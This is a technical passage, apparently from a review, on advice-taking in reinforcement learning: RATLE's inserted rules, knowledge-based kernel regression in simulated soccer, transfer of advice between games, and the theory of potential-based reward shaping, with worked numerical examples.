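Every piece of advice beat the baseline, and Maclin and Shavlik reported the differences as significant with 99% confidence, although Nandivada complains that they did not name their statistical method. The advice about eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number of enemies destroyed, and the advice about being surrounded kept the agent alive longest. This is decent evidence that the agents used the content of the advice, rather than benefiting from a side effect of a bigger network.

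The totals fit a scoring scheme of about 0.7 for a reward, 0.9 for an enemy and −1 for being caught, which reproduces all five to within 0.03. For the baseline, it gives 3.09 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.30, against a reported 1.32. Advice raised the total score by 30% to 52%, or by 17% to 30% without the penalty for being caught, which nearly every agent incurred. Gustafson called the improvements minor. The agents were still bad at the game, and no group survived on average for even a tenth of the 500 steps.

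Judging by the table, the agents with SimpleMoves and ElimEnemies seem to have collected more rewards than the baseline agents mainly because they lived longer. They collected 9.6 and 9.1 rewards per 100 steps, respectively, close to the baseline's 9.4. Only the agents with NonLocalMoves collected noticeably faster, at 10.1. The agents with Surrounded lived longest but collected just 7.5 per 100 steps, and they had the lowest total of the four advised groups.

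In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik inserted the advice before training, after 1,000 games or after 2,000. All three groups converged to about the same level. A network that had already formed its own estimates could have been harder to advise than a blank one, so the result supports the idea of an observer who steps in when something goes wrong. Agents advised earlier still play more games well during training.

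The 1994 experiments gave each agent one piece of advice, which Nandivada lists as a weakness. Maclin and Shavlik addressed this in 1996 and found that a later piece of advice can add to the gains from an earlier one. They also found their method more powerful than a naive technique for using advice. The simplest alternative to insertion would be to keep the rule outside the network and obey it whenever its conditions hold, but the learner could then never soften the rule or add an exception.

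These experiments don't show how many games advice saves, because they compare agents after a fixed amount of training. Gustafson objects that this doesn't directly address the original complaint about reinforcement learning, that it needs a great many games. It would help to know how long the baseline takes to reach 1.9, if it ever does.

### Does further training wash out bad advice?

Maclin and Shavlik relied on Q-learning to weaken bad advice, but their evidence that it does so is indirect. They claimed significant gains "given good advice", and none of the four findings in their summary of the 1996 paper concerns wrong advice. Stone (2004) asked his students in *Reinforcement Learning*, the slides for a graduate course at the University of Texas, "Would forgetting advice be as easy as they make it sound?"

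The network's arithmetic gives a partial answer. In the same example, suppose the advice is wrong and moving east is worth 0.3, as the network estimated before the advice. The agent moves east expecting 0.74 and gets results worth 0.3, so the error is −0.44. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's share in causing it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on the link from the advice unit to "move east" drops from 0.5 to 0.461. The weights on the two conditions each drop from 4 to 3.998, about a seventeenth as much.

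So the network corrects wrong advice mostly by weakening the link that carries it, and hardly changes the advice's conditions. If the rest of the network stays fixed, each further visit shrinks the link by about 8%. After ten visits, the estimate for moving east is 0.496, just below the 0.5 for moving south, so the agent stops going east.

The link is still at 0.22, though, nearly half its original strength. The agent has no reason to try the move again, so it collects no more evidence against it and the rest of the advice stays in the network. If the estimate for moving south later falls to 0.45, the agent will follow the advice again until a few more bad results weaken the link. An agent that explores at random would keep weakening it, only more slowly. Nandivada mentions that Maclin and Shavlik had in mind, for future work, replaying stored experience to the network from time to time,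 which would allow more corrections without more bad moves.

Until wrong advice fades, it also distorts the estimated values of earlier states, because Q-learning passes values back to them. While the network wrongly estimates the value of moving east as 0.74, the step before looks worth up to 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67 instead of 0.45, which draws the agent towards the situation where the advice is bad. The network has to unlearn those estimates too.

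One unit covers every board where its conditions hold, so a correction on one of those boards carries over to the others. In the key-and-door robot's table, each square needed its own correction. Sharing corrections helps when the rule is wrong everywhere, but it is a drawback when the rule is wrong only sometimes. For example, if going east is good advice except when there is a wall to the east, the bad results at walls weaken the rule in all cases and the good results elsewhere strengthen it again, so the link's strength settles somewhere in between.

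To do better, the network has to learn the exception, which the zero-weighted links allow. The link from "wall to the east" has to become negative enough to switch the unit off. With the numbers above, if the unit's link to "move east" stays at 0.5 and only the new link changes, about 600 bad moves beside a wall would bring the unit's output down from 0.88 to one half. The exact number depends on the learning rate and on what else in the network changes, but it is far more than ten. A network of this kind can therefore drop a bad rule much faster than it can repair a good rule that is missing a condition.

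Results from classification support this. Shavlik reports that KBANN's networks are good at deleting irrelevant material from a set of rules but cope less well when rules are missing. He suggests adding new units during training to make up for the missing rules. In RATLE, the ordinary hidden units partly serve this purpose, since they keep learning from reward about situations that no advice covers.

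### When the advice hides something better

In all these cases, the agent discovers the mistake by following the advice. But advice that leads to a tolerable result can also keep the agent from discovering a better one, as with the robot and the unlocked door. Suppose that moving east is really worth 0.6 and moving south 0.9, but without advice the network's estimates are 0.3 for east and 0.5 for south. The agent goes south, sees better results than it expected and soon values that move at 0.9. With the advice, the estimate for east starts at 0.74, so the agent goes east instead. Training lowers that estimate to the correct 0.6, which is still above the 0.5 for south. Unless random moves send the agent south often enough to correct the other estimate, it keeps going east and does worse than it would have without the advice, even though the advice was reasonable.

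A high rate of random exploration would solve this, but the agent would make more random moves in a game where one of them can be fatal. The agent is likely to recover eventually, because it needs only a few moves south at separate times, whereas the robot needed four lucky moves in a row.

Shavlik endorses an idea of Geoffrey Hinton's that would make wrong advice harder to remove. Training often includes weight decay, a small steady pull of every weight towards zero that discourages needless complexity. Hinton's idea is that in knowledge-based networks the pull should be towards the initial values, to preserve the original rules. This makes sense when the rules are good and data is scarce, but if the advice is bad, it weakly pulls the weights back towards the mistake throughout training.

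Training can also change what a rule means. The unit for "Surrounded" starts with a clear definition, but training can change it in any way that reduces the error. An observer who later uses "Surrounded" in new advice may then be referring to something other than the original definition. Shavlik raises this problem for methods that extract rules from a trained network, since they rely on each unit still matching its label. Such methods existed by 1993 and would let an observer check how training had changed the advice.

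### Bigger networks, hidden enemies and the strength of advice

Stone's slides list several other questions about the system but give no answers. One is whether growing the network slows learning. Gustafson had argued four years earlier that the extra units and connections might increase the training needed. In a network with 60 inputs and 9 outputs, one new unit connected to every input and output adds 70 weights, including its bias, and a plan or loop needs several units.

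However, Shavlik cites several groups who found that knowledge-based networks train faster than standard ones, presumably because the rules give them a good starting point. Those groups mostly studied tasks where the network learns from labelled examples. In Maclin and Shavlik's game, the advised agents were ahead after the same number of games, so any slowdown was smaller than the benefit of the advice. One could measure the slowdown by comparing them with agents whose networks had grown by the same number of units with random weights.

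Another question on Stone's slides is what difference it makes that the agent cannot see enemies behind walls. The observer presumably sees the whole board, but the agent can apply the observer's rule about nearby enemies only to those its sensors detect. Training cannot fix this, because two boards that differ only in a hidden enemy give the network the same inputs and therefore the same Q-values. The best it can learn is an average of the two boards' values.

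Stone also asks how the advice weights are set and why it matters. The first of two settings is the strength of the link from the unit to the action. If the link is too weak, the agent behaves as it did before, and if it is too strong, the agent follows bad advice for longer, though not in proportion to the link's strength. In the example, starting the link at 2 instead of 0.5 raises the number of bad moves from 10 to 27.

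The second is the size of the weights on the conditions. With weights of 10 and a bias of −15, the unit would be much closer to a strict "and", with an output of 0.993 when both conditions hold. But it would respond so little to small changes in its inputs that each correction to its conditions would be about 16 times smaller than with weights of 4, and experience could barely refine the rule.

In RATLE, the balance between advice and experience depends on initial weights that an observer never sees and would not know how to choose. The balance also shifts during training in ways that are hard to predict. When Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues turned to simulated football, they stopped inserting units and set the balance explicitly, with a penalty for each violation of the advice. Slack variables measured the violations.

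## Advice as soft constraints in simulated soccer

From 2005, Maclin, Shavlik and their colleagues used a learner for simulated soccer that stores its experience and periodically computes new Q-values from it. They add advice to this calculation as a constraint that the solution can violate, but with a penalty.

### KeepAway and BreakAway

The group tested the method in the software simulator of RoboCup, a project to build robot soccer teams as good as human ones. A full match is too complex for most experiments, so researchers use smaller games such as KeepAway, which Stone and Richard Sutton introduced in 2001. In the version the group used, three keepers try to hold on to the ball while two takers chase it, and the keepers earn a reward for every moment they have it. The keeper with the ball can hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one.

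Maclin and colleagues developed BreakAway, a game in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalie. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass, or move towards the goal, away from it, or to the left or right around it. The reward is 2 for a goal, -1 for losing the ball or running out of time, and 0 for a missed shot. They chose 0 because they did not want to discourage shooting, so the rewards already contained a small hint from the designers.

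In both games, only the player with the ball learns, and the others follow hand-coded strategies. The learner receives 13 numbers, mostly distances and angles between players. The simulator adds noise to what players sense and do, so even a well-chosen pass sometimes goes out of bounds.

### Estimating Q-values with a linear program

The learner has a separate formula for each action. The formula multiplies each feature of the state (each of the 13 numbers, for example) by a weight and adds the results to a constant b. Every 100 games, for each action, the learner takes stored states in which a player chose that action. It computes a target value y for each state from the reward that followed and its current estimate for the next step, then looks for weights that reproduce the targets.

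With noisy data an exact match is rarely possible, and a formula that reproduced every quirk of the examples would do badly in new states. *Support-vector regression* finds a compromise by minimizing

Σ|wᵢ| + ν|b| + C Σ eₖ

subject to −eₖ ≤ wᵀxₖ + b − yₖ ≤ eₖ for every example k.

Here wᵀxₖ is the weighted sum of the features in state xₖ. Each eₖ is a slack variable, which measures how far the solution misses a requirement. If the target is 1.2 and the formula gives 0.9, then eₖ is 0.3. The first two terms penalize complexity, so a weight stays at 0 unless a nonzero value lowers the error penalty by more than it adds to these terms. C sets the size of the error penalty. Maclin and colleagues set it to 100 divided by the number of examples, so an average error of 0.1 adds 10 to the total being minimized. The problem is linear in the unknowns, so it is a *linear program*, and standard software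 can find the best solution.

A formula that is linear in distance cannot give shooting its highest value at medium range. The group therefore also divided each feature into intervals, or *tiles*, and gave the learner a yes-or-no input for each tile. Without tiles, its KeepAway learners did only slightly better than a random policy.

### From single examples to whole regions

Advice covers a whole region of states, such as every position near the goal, while an ordinary training example describes only one state. Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik (2002), in *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, had already found a way to use knowledge about whole regions in classification. They described each region with linear inequalities and required all of it to lie on the correct side of the boundary between two classes. One test was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede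 genes. An ordinary classifier of the same type made 9 errors in 106 cases, and adding 14 existing rules reduced this to 5, even though none of the rules matched any training example. KBANN, the group's earlier method of building rules into a network, made 4 errors with a more complex classifier.

Mangasarian, Shavlik and Wild (2004), in *Knowledge-Based Kernel Approximation*, extended the idea from classes to numbers, which made it usable for Q-values. The method became known as knowledge-based kernel regression. (A kernel is a function that compares pairs of examples and lets the method fit curves. The soccer learners used tiles instead.) Each piece of advice has the form

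if Bx ≤ d, then f(x) ≥ hᵀx + β.

The inequalities Bx ≤ d define the region, with one row of the matrix B for each condition. In that region, the advice sets a lower bound on the function f, and this bound can vary with the state x.

The shooting rule from the BreakAway experiments fits this form. If the player is within 15 m of the centre of the goal and the angle between the goal centre and the goalie is at least 25 degrees, then the Q-value of shooting is at least 1. Let x be the pair (distance, angle). The conditions become distance ≤ 15 and −angle ≤ −25, so B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and d is (15, −25). The bound is constant, so h = 0 and β = 1.

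The region contains infinitely many states, but a linear program can take only a finite number of constraints. Mangasarian and colleagues solved this with a *theorem of the alternative*, a type of result which states that exactly one of two systems has a solution. Here, a solution to one system would be a state in the region that breaks the rule. A solution to the other is a set of multipliers u, one for each condition, with

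Bᵀu + w − h = 0, b − dᵀu ≥ β and u ≥ 0.

So as long as the region is not empty, the rule holds throughout it exactly when such multipliers exist.

We can easily check that the rule holds throughout the region if such multipliers exist. The equation gives wᵀx = hᵀx − uᵀBx. Inside the region Bx is at most d, and u has no negative entries, so uᵀBx is at most uᵀd. Therefore wᵀx + b is at least hᵀx − uᵀd + b, which is at least hᵀx + β. The theorem adds the converse, that if the rule holds everywhere in the region, such multipliers exist. All these conditions are linear in w, b and u, so the solver can treat the multipliers as extra unknowns.

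### The price of an exception

Suppose the formula for shooting is −0.02 × distance + 0.04 × angle + b, with every other weight at 0. Its value falls with distance and rises with angle, so among the states the rule covers, it is lowest at 15 m and 25 degrees, where it equals −0.3 + 1 + b, or 0.7 + b. The multipliers give the same number, because the equation requires u to be (0.02, 0.04) and the inequality then becomes 0.7 + b ≥ 1.

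With b = 0.4, the worst state is worth 1.1 and the whole region satisfies the rule. With b = 0.2, the worst state is worth 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. If the stored examples support 0.2, a hard constraint would force the learner to change the formula against the evidence. Mangasarian and colleagues therefore added slack to the advice as well, so the learner minimizes

Σ|wᵢ| + ν|b| + C Σ eₖ + µ₁ Σ zᵢ + µ₂ ζ

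subject to the earlier constraints on the examples, and to

−z ≤ Bᵀu + w − h ≤ z, b − dᵀu + ζ ≥ β, u ≥ 0 and ζ ≥ 0.

The number ζ allows for a shortfall in the bound, and the list of numbers z allows for mismatches in the equation. If z is 0, then b = 0.2 requires ζ = 0.1. Maclin and colleagues started the penalty weight µ₂ at 100, so this violation adds a penalty of 10, the same as an average error of 0.1 on the training examples. They reduced the penalties with experience by a factor of exp(−games/2500), so the penalty for the same violation falls to about 3.7 after 2,500 games and about 0.18 after 10,000.

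The other kind of slack makes the actual penalty much harder to predict. Raising the second multiplier from 0.04 to 0.044 adds 25 × 0.004 = 0.1 to the bound, so ζ can be 0. With µ₁ at its starting value of 10, the mismatch of 0.004 adds a penalty of only 0.04, and the solver will pick this option because the penalty is smaller. In effect, the rule counts as satisfied because it would hold for a slightly different formula. The reduction is so large because 25, the angle in degrees, is a large number, which means that the strength of the advice depends partly on the units of the features.

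Features that a rule doesn't mention caused another problem. The rule about shooting places no condition on the time left, so the column for time in B contains only zeros, and the equation forces the weight on time to be 0. This is because the rule also covers impossible states, such as those with a million seconds left, where any other weight could break it. In KeepAway, the group found it had to add the legal range of every feature to the conditions. Otherwise the learner could only obey the advice completely or discard it.

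### "Prefer Shoot to Pass"

The KeepAway advisor still had to write advice in terms of Q-values. One rule required that, when the nearest taker was at least 8 m away, the value of holding the ball exceed the average value of holding by at least 1 for each metre beyond 8. The learner computed the average from its own data, so the advisor did not have to guess the general level of the Q-values, but still had to decide how much each extra metre should add.

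In BreakAway, a goal earns 2 and a missed shot 0, so the rule that shooting is worth at least 1 implies that at least half of the shots it covers go in. In the group's later experiments, a goal earned 1 and everything else 0, so the same rule would have implied that every such shot goes in.

Maclin and colleagues therefore introduced preference advice, such as "if you are within 15 m and the angle is at least 25 degrees, prefer Shoot to Pass". In symbols, with p for the preferred action and n for the other one,

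if Bx ≤ d, then Qₚ(x) − Qₙ(x) ≥ β.

The same theorem turns this into a finite set of constraints, with the difference between the two actions' weights in place of w. The learner has to solve for all the actions in a single program because a constraint now links the formulas for two actions.

An advisor can state a preference without knowing what Q-values are. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2005), in *Knowledge Transfer Via Advice Taking*, add that a preference still makes sense in a task with a different range of Q-values. But it gives the learner less information than a bound on a Q-value. If the advice is to prefer shooting to passing, and the learner values passing at 0.9 and shooting at 0.7, the solver can raise the value of shooting or lower the value of passing. It picks whichever change gives the lower value of the objective it is minimizing.

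### Experiments in 2005

In KeepAway, the group gave its learners two pieces of advice about when to hold the ball and when to pass, based on rules that Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues had used in their experiments with English advice. Over ten runs of 2,500 games, the advised learners kept the ball longer than those without advice, and the difference at the end was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

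The BreakAway experiment compared learners with preferences, learners with bounds on Q-values and learners without advice, again over ten runs each. After 25,000 games, the learners with preferences earned more reward per game than either other group (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Maclin and colleagues show the size of these gaps only in a graph. The setup was fair to the learners without advice, since they tuned C for that group and reused the value for the other two.

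The advantage over Q-value bounds is weaker evidence that preferences are a better form of advice, because the two groups of learners received different advice. The learners with bounds had one rule for each of the six actions, including three rules against moving away, left or right in certain positions. The learners with preferences had rules for two situations, one in which shooting was better than the five other actions and one in which passing was. Some of the gain could come from the content of the advice rather than its form.

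All the advice in these two experiments was sensible. Neither experiment included harmful advice.

### A simpler method, from regions to points

In *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods* (2006), Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues replaced their multipliers with a much simpler method. It samples states that match a rule's conditions and applies the advice to each one separately. For the shooting rule, every sampled state has the constraint Q(shoot) + m ≥ 1, where m is the slack for that state alone. The method penalizes the average slack over the sample. If too few real states match, it generates random ones.

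This changes the penalty for exceptions. In the worked example with b = 0.2, most of the region satisfies the rule, and only shots from near the 15 m line at angles below about 27.5 degrees fall short. The older method bases the penalty on the worst state in the region, however rare it is. The newer method penalizes the average shortfall across the sample, which is 0.005 if 10 of 100 states fall short by an average of 0.05.

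Maclin and colleagues saw this as a better way of correcting advice. The slack in the older method in effect rotates or shifts a rule's conditions, which is not always how a person would want to change the rule. With the newer method, a few ordinary training examples that contradict a rule can override it where it fails and leave it in force elsewhere, provided the tiles allow the formulas to bend there. RATLE, by contrast, was slow to repair a good rule that lacked a condition. The older method does, however, cover every state in the region, even with no data.

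The experiments tested both methods in BreakAway with two attackers against a goalie, using ten runs of 5,000 games. The advice was imperfect, though not deliberately so. One rule told a player in the lower-right corner to pass, to draw the goalie to one side and open up a shot for the teammate. Learners using the newer method scored significantly more often than learners without advice at all five checkpoints, from 1,000 to 5,000 games. With the older method, the advantage was significant only up to 3,000 games. The newer method also took about half the computing time.

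In this experiment the advice penalties shrank far faster, by a factor of e every 100 games. A penalty that began at 100,000 was down to about 12 after 1,000 games and below 0.001 after 2,000. The advised learners were still ahead at 5,000 games, when the advice no longer constrained them, so the lasting benefit must have come from the better experience they collected early on.

### Rules from one game as advice for another

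Someone has to write the advice, so Lisa Torrey, with Shavlik, Maclin and Trevor Walker, looked for ways to derive it from a learner's earlier training. *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task* (2005), by Torrey, Walker and colleagues, started from the Q-value formulas of a trained KeepAway player. A person matched the features and actions of KeepAway to those of BreakAway. Wherever the KeepAway formulas gave one action a clearly higher value than the others, the system advised the BreakAway learner to prefer the matching action.

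KeepAway has no shooting, so the person told the system to imagine a teammate in the left side of the goal, then in the right side. If passing to this teammate would have been the best choice in KeepAway, the advice for BreakAway was to shoot. Copying the Q-values from KeepAway would have been less useful, because KeepAway rewards long games and BreakAway rewards ending the game quickly with a goal.

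Torrey and colleagues called the result a "modest advantage". Over ten runs of 10,000 games each, the advised learners performed slightly worse than the unadvised learners for about the first 2,500 games, but better by the end.

The following year, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, in *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, replaced the formulas with rules. Their system picks clear examples of good and bad decisions from recorded games. A pass counts as good, for example, if a teammate caught it and its Q-value was clearly higher than those of the other actions. A program then searches for a logical rule that separates the good examples from the bad ones. One rule from KeepAway recommended a pass to a teammate more than 14 m away when an opponent was within 7 m and no opponent blocked the way. The system translated the rule into preferences for BreakAway, and a person added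 tips about what was new in that game, such as when to shoot.

With three attackers against a defender and a goalie, learners given both transferred rules and tips scored significantly more often than unadvised learners at nearly every point in 5,000 games. They also did better than learners given only the rules or only the tips.

Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009) give the fullest results in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*. They also cover a third game, MoveDownfield, which the group introduced in 2006 and in which the attackers try to carry the ball across a line. For each comparison, they averaged 25 runs of 3,000 games and measured the area between the learning curves. Dividing that area by 3,000 gives the average gain per game.

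| Old game | New game | Tips from a person | Average gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeepAway, 3 against 2 | BreakAway, 3 against 2 | Passing, shooting, moving | 5.9 to 10.0 more goals per 100 games |
| MoveDownfield, 3 against 2 | BreakAway, 3 against 2 | Shooting | 5.1 to 9.3 more goals per 100 games |
| BreakAway, 2 against 1 | BreakAway, 3 against 2 | None | 2.1 to 6.8 more goals per 100 games |
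| MoveDownfield, 3 against 2 | MoveDownfield, 4 against 3 | None | 1.2 to 2.1 more reward per game |
| KeepAway, 3 against 2 | KeepAway, 4 against 3 | None | Between 0.04 seconds less and 0.13 seconds more possession |

The smaller version of BreakAway seems to have helped least, although it is the game most similar to the full version. The lack of tips for those learners probably explains much of this. In a separate test, rules transferred from MoveDownfield helped significantly without any tips, and adding the tips produced a further significant gain.

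Some of the learned rules would not have occurred to most advisors. One rule for shooting required the player to be at least 6 m from the goal, whereas a person would probably have set a maximum. Torrey and colleagues suggest that a maximum was unnecessary because wide shooting angles are only available at reasonable distances.

### What happened when the advice was wrong

Torrey and colleagues also tested deliberately bad advice. In 2006 they reversed the inequalities in their tips, advising attackers to pass backwards, shoot from far away at narrow angles and keep moving when close to the goal. Learners that received only this advice did worse than unadvised learners at first, but caught up completely within the 5,000 games. When learners also had the good passing rules from KeepAway, the reversed tips reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

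In the 2009 experiments, learners with good transferred rules and reversed tips did about as well as unadvised learners. Torrey and colleagues concluded that users "need not worry about providing perfect advice". These tests are much better evidence on bad advice than anything from RATLE, but they support a narrower conclusion than that.

The reversed tips were easy to recognize as bad, because a long shot at a narrow angle nearly always fails and the learner gets a reward of 0 straight away. They also couldn't make early play much worse, because a beginner in BreakAway hardly ever scores. Advice is more dangerous when it works fairly well and keeps the learner from trying something better, like the advice that sends the key-and-door robot to fetch a useless key. None of these experiments was designed to test that kind of advice.

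The penalties also shrank as the number of games grew, whatever the quality of the advice. The learners might have recovered because the slack let their experience outweigh the bad tips, or only because the tips lost influence over time. Torrey and colleagues did not report a test of the reversed tips with a constant penalty, which would have separated the two explanations.

In principle, slack lets the learner violate any rule at any time if the evidence is strong enough. But when the advice and the data conflict, the solver compares the penalties for departing from each, and has no other way to determine which is wrong. Mangasarian and colleagues gave their method two deliberately false data points along with a correct rule, and the rule cut the average error from 0.31 to 0.09. If the rule had been false and the points correct, the same penalties would have moved the answer away from the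 truth.

Once the penalties reach zero, the learner does the same calculation as one that never had advice, so bad advice can do lasting harm only through the examples collected while following it. As with the key-and-door robot, those examples may contain almost nothing about a better action. The 2009 system partly guards against a related problem, forgetting which moves were bad, by reserving a quarter of each training set for exploratory moves. When it runs short of such moves, it creates some by using its current formulas to score actions it didn't take, but these examples cannot reveal a mistake in those formulas.

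Decaying the penalty also removes good advice. If a rule warns against a rare but serious mistake, and the learner never makes the mistake because it follows the rule, it will have no data to support the warning once the penalty has faded. RATLE had the opposite problem, because a rule could remain in the network after the learner had stopped using it.

### The work behind the method

The method needs good features, because an advisor can only write rules about the 13 distances and angles that a person chose. A rule's conditions must also be linear and all hold at once. To express "one of my teammates is 10 to 20 m away", Torrey and colleagues had to add up the yes-or-no tiles for that interval, one for each teammate, and require a total of at least 1.

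The learner periodically solves the whole problem from scratch because it cannot update its formulas after each move as Q-learning does. In the first BreakAway experiment, it did this every 100 games, or 250 times in a run of 25,000. To keep this manageable, Maclin and colleagues used at most 2,000 examples per action, half drawn evenly from all earlier games and half mostly from recent ones. An advantage of starting from scratch, compared with RATLE, is that each new calculation uses the advisor's rule exactly as written, so its terms cannot drift in meaning during training.

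Someone also has to set the penalties, which are the main control over how far the learner trusts its advisor. Maclin and colleagues picked 10 and 100 for their first BreakAway experiment without trying other values. When they tuned µ₁ for the same game a year later, with different rewards and a much faster decay, the best setting was 100,000. Knowing soccer does not help an advisor choose between such numbers, and the group did not prove that any particular choice leaves the learner's final policy unharmed.

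## Reward shaping that cannot change the best policy

The soccer group had no proof that its advice would not harm the learner's final policy. For reward shaping, which gives the learner advice as extra reward, such a proof has existed since 1999. The theory behind it also explains why an earlier attempt went wrong.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

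Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a corridor of four squares, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move earns −1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. From the left-hand square, the direct route earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right before the goal. The direct route now earns 106 points. But a step right earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth between two squares. A thousand of these round trips followed by the direct route earn 1,106 points, and each additional round trip adds one more.

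Discounting can hide the fault. With the key-and-door robot's discount factor of 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth only 5.8 from the left-hand square, while the direct route is worth 78.3. Looping is worth more only when the factor is above about 0.995. A designer could therefore test the bonus with a lower discount factor, see no harm, and then get an agent that loops with a higher one.

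### The theorem and its proof

In the corridor, the obvious repair is to charge 3 points for every move to the left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this repair. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it seems. On each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

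F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that a policy is best with the extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This holds for any Φ, even a badly mistaken one. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Over three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

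The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N moves, the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the path never ends, the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 because γᴺ does. If the path does end, the designer can set the potential of the end state to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent is in s₀ before it acts, so the return of every path from there changes by this same amount. A policy's value is an average over the paths it produces, so the values of all policies also change by that amount and their order stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly best policy therefore also stays nearly best.

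Klassen's potentials for the corridor are 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right. Setting the potential to 0 at the goal gives the following numbers.

| | Original rewards | Plain bonus of 3 | Potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One lap (right, then left) | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Move into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Direct route | 97 | 106 | 97 |

A lap costs 2 points again, as it did before anyone added a reward, but each step towards the goal still earns something straight away. (Klassen gives the goal itself a potential of 9, so the last move earns the full 100. With only one goal, this adds the same 9 points to every route that gets there.)

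The theorem also shows how to fix the bonus for the useless key. When the door was unlocked, a bonus of 60 points made it best for the robot to fetch the key in every trial. Suppose the designer instead gives a potential of 60 to every state in which the robot holds the key, and 0 to all others. Picking up the key earns 0.9 × 60 = 54 points. Each of the next seven moves loses 6 points, because 0.9 × 60 − 60 = −6, and going through the door loses 60. Discounted to the start, these add up to 39.4 − 20.5 − 18.8, which is 0 apart from rounding. The route with the key is therefore still worth 31.4, less than the 72.9 for the direct route to the door.

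### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of extra reward is safe in general. For any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials, someone can construct a task in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about where actions lead and what they earn cannot rule that task out. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular tasks. The plain bonus in the corridor is harmless at a discount factor of 0.9, and so is any bonus of less than about 57 points for the key.

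A designer who knows more about the task can add a wider range of rewards without changing the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an extra reward whose average is the same for every action in every state. This reward doesn't alter the policy, but designing it requires knowing the exact transition probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. According to the lecture notes, the original proof of necessity assumes a "complete" set of possible transitions, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 with weaker assumptions.

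### Advice about actions

A potential on states can express "this square is promising", but much advice is about moves. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed two ways to extend the method to potentials Φ(s, a), which rate an action in a state.

In *look-ahead advice*, the extra reward uses the next action a′ as well as the next state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The terms cancel along a path as before, but leave −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. The agent therefore learns a Q-value for each action that is too low by that action's potential.

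Suppose the door is locked again, and the advice gives a potential of 10 to going north from the start. The true value of north is 31.4. Going east first adds two moves to the trip, so it is worth 100 × 0.9¹³ = 25.4. With look-ahead advice, the agent learns 21.4 for north and 25.4 for east, so if it picks the higher number, it goes east, against the advice. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, which restores north to 31.4. Adding it back also makes the advice work from the first move, because north already scores 10 when every learned value is still 0.

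*Look-back advice* compares the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋) / γ,

where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. Adding up the extra rewards from the current move onwards leaves −Φ(s₋, a₋) / γ. This term concerns a move the agent has already made, so it is the same for every action it might take now, and the agent can choose by its learned Q-values alone.

If advised moves have a potential of 10, a second advised move right after the first earns 10 − 11.1 = −1.1, and any other move earns −11.1. The advised move immediately looks 10 points better, but the agent loses 11.1 points on the following move, which is 10 after discounting and cancels the difference.

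However, the reward now depends on how the agent reached the current state, which the state does not record. Each Q-value therefore includes an average over the different ways of reaching that state. This average is the same for all actions only if the agent's choice of action does not depend on how it got there, so the argument suits learners that evaluate the policy they are following. Sarsa is one such learner, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next.

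*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) extended potential-based advice to agents that learn probabilities for their actions rather than one fixed action per state. It showed that shaping also preserves the best stochastic policies.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that changing the starting Q-values can reproduce the effect of shaping with potentials on states. It compares a Q-learner that starts with its usual table and receives the shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

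Suppose both learners start in the left-hand square of the corridor, with the potentials above, and step right. The shaped learner's table holds only zeros, so its error is the reward of −1 plus the shaping bonus of 3, which is 2. The other learner receives only the −1, but its table starts with 3 for the next square and 0 for the one it left, so its error is −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. Both raise their estimates by the same amount, and Wiewiora shows by induction that their updates stay equal for as long as they have the same experiences.

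The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, including those with random exploration, depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state. Learners that use these methods choose each action with the same probability, whichever way the designer gives the advice.

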